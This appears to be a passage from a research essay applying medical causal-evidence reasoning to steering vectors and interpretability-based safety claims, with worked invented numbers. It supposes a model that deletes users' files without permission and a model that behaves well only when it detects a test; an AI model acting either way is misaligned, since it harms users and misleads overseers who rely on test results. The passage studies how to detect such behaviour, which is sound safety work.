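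Berzuini and Bernardinelli give an invented example in which the two parts cancel. A drug raises the share of patients with controlled blood pressure from 20 to 80 per cent, yet 9.2 per cent of patients have a cardiovascular event with or without it. Among similar people who don't take the drug, the risk is 6 per cent with controlled pressure and 10 per cent without. If blood pressure were all that mattered, the risk should have fallen from

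0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 10% = 9.2%

to

0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 10% = 6.8%

The target therefore contributes −2.4 points. Since the net effect is zero, the drug's other effects contribute +2.4. A doctor would call the drug a success after looking only at blood pressure, but would conclude that lowering blood pressure is useless after looking only at events.

To get from E₁ to N we need a further premise about the other routes:

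| What we know about the other routes | What follows for the net effect |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing |
| There are none | N = E₁ |
| Together they contribute at most ε in either direction | N lies between E₁ − ε and E₁ + ε, so its sign is known if ε is smaller than the size of E₁ |
| Together they contribute r, which someone has measured | N = E₁ + r |

Berzuini and Bernardinelli use this kind of bound in reverse, to infer the effect of changing a target from a drug trial. If a drug lowers risk by 3 to 5 points and its other effects change risk by at most 1 point in either direction, changing the target must lower risk by 2 to 6 points. If the other effects could change risk by up to 4 points, changing the target could have any effect from lowering risk by 9 points to raising it by 1.

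Knowing one route can still help predict the outcome. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a steering vector reduces harm by 2 points through its target, and that ten other routes each add or remove 1 point with equal probability. If the ten are independent, harm has a 62 per cent chance of falling, a 21 per cent chance of staying the same and a 17 per cent chance of rising. The known route therefore makes harm much more likely to fall than to rise. But if all ten routes move together, they add or remove 10 points, and harm is as likely to rise as to fall. Howick warns against assuming that the mechanisms in a body are independent, and superposition is a reason for the same caution about models.

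### A claim about untested inputs

A developer might argue that a model is safe because suppressing the internal cause of an unsafe behaviour also prevents it on untested inputs. Suppose a model sometimes deletes a user's files without permission. Researchers find a direction that is active whenever this happens, steer against it, and see no deletions in 3,000 test prompts.

The tests produced no deletions in 3,000 prompts. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of that would be about 5 per cent, so the rate on prompts like these is probably lower than 1 in 1,000. This inference requires no knowledge of the mechanism, but it doesn't apply to other kinds of prompts. For those, the developer is relying on the claim about what causes the deletions.

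Berzuini and Bernardinelli ask four questions about any treatment, and this claim needs a good answer to each. The first is whether the intervention changes its target. The cancer drug tipifarnib blocks an enzyme that attaches the protein KRAS to the cell membrane, where KRAS drives tumour growth. Another enzyme can attach KRAS instead, so KRAS may keep working. Models can have similar backups. After researchers erased information about parts of speech from one layer of BERT, later layers partly rebuilt it.

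The next question is whether changing the target changes the outcome. The direction may accompany the deletions without causing them, like the extra heartbeats in the third explanation of CAST. Steering against the direction stopped the deletions in the tests, which is some evidence that it causes them, but a control with random vectors would strengthen that evidence.

The developer must also show that the relationship holds on inputs unlike the test prompts. For side effects, it often does not. For example, one difference-of-means vector kept its intended effect in new languages, but its harm more than doubled.

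The remaining question, which Berzuini and Bernardinelli call closure, is whether other routes could change the decision. Suppose that the known direction had caused deletions on 2 per cent of prompts and that an unrelated confusion about file names causes them on 1 prompt in 2,000. Even if steering removes the first cause completely, the second remains. There is about a 22 per cent chance that 3,000 tests would show no deletions, but a million real conversations would still produce about 500. Users who search for inputs that trigger the confusion could cause many more.

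It is especially hard to establish that a behaviour will not occur, because the claim covers every route on every input. A claim that the behaviour will be rarer requires much less. Berzuini and Bernardinelli ask researchers to consider whether unresolved pathways could change the decision, but not to know every pathway. They add that failing to detect harm is reassuring only if the study would probably have detected a harm large enough to matter.

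Knowing a mechanism is much more useful for warning of harm than for ruling it out, because one harmful route is enough to justify a test, while ruling out harm requires understanding every route. The painkiller benoxaprofen worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65, then killed some elderly patients. Howick and colleagues say doctors should have suspected this, because the liver breaks the drug down and frail elderly people have reduced liver function. Similarly, a vector that overlaps with refusal is worth testing for jailbreaks, even though low overlap doesn't show that a vector is safe.

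### How much weight forecasts can bear

Forecasts of side effects might help to bound the other routes. In the cases where Ong and colleagues' method predicted the largest effects, it got the direction right 68 to 78 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Take the middle of that range, 73 per cent, and suppose that a safety argument depends on ten such forecasts. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

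0.73¹⁰ ≈ 0.043

or about 4 per cent. To be 90 per cent sure of all ten, each forecast would have to be right about 99 per cent of the time.

The errors in the forecasts for one vector are probably not independent, because all the forecasts use the same estimate of how the vector's effect travels through the model. A single trade-off between elaborate and terse replies also explains much of the variation in the side effects. If the method misjudges where a vector lies on that trade-off, it will predict the wrong sign for many side effects.

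We can see what this does with invented numbers. Suppose that for 70 per cent of vectors each sign is right 85 per cent of the time, and for the other 30 per cent of vectors only 45 per cent of the time. The overall accuracy is still 73 per cent:

| | All ten signs right | Six or more signs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 4% | 3% |
| Some vectors harder to forecast than others | 14% | 15% |

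Dependence makes a perfect set of forecasts more likely, but it also makes a mostly wrong set five times as likely. A developer therefore can't treat 4 per cent as the real figure, or be reassured because the real figure is probably higher. Checking a few forecasts by measurement would help, because several errors in the sample would suggest that the vector is one of the difficult ones.

Even if the method correctly predicted the signs of ten effects, we couldn't infer the sign of their net effect, because the method doesn't predict sizes on a usable scale. Nine small improvements and one large harm can add up to a net harm.

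### Whether looking inside still helps

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal mechanisms behind a network's behaviour, and examines whether it makes models safer. The case for it begins with the limits of behavioural tests, which a model could pass by behaving well only when it detects a test. The calculation from 3,000 clean prompts would then not apply to the model's behaviour outside tests. Evidence from inside the model might reveal the difference.

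The argument against it is Howick's first objection. Barez and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to the field, say it is unclear whether current methods are good enough for the failures that behavioural tests handle badly. They list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk. Past interventions justify that worry, since locating a fact inside GPT-J did not show where to edit it.

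Both arguments are sound, and together they support using internal evidence to decide what to test and how to interpret the results, much as EBM+ combines evidence of mechanisms with trials. Behaviour alone can mislead, as the defenders say, but they would need to show that their methods find most of the routes to a harmful behaviour before internal analysis could replace testing.

Steering can be part of such a test. Suppose a developer finds a direction that tracks whether a model treats a prompt as a test, and subtracting it raises the rate of harmful answers from 1 to 5 per cent. The model may have been behaving well because it recognised the tests, but the subtraction may also have weakened refusal directly, as the JSON vector did. To separate these explanations, the developer could try other vectors that disturb the model equally but are unrelated to tests. If those also raise the rate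 to 5 per cent, the original result is not evidence that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

A rate that stays at 1 per cent is harder to interpret, because it is reassuring only if the model stopped recognising tests. The information that it is being tested may have survived in another form or returned in a later layer, so the developer should train new classifiers on the later layers of the steered model and ask the model directly whether it thinks it is being tested. If either check still detects recognition, the steering has not removed its target, and the unchanged rate is weak evidence of how the model behaves outside tests.
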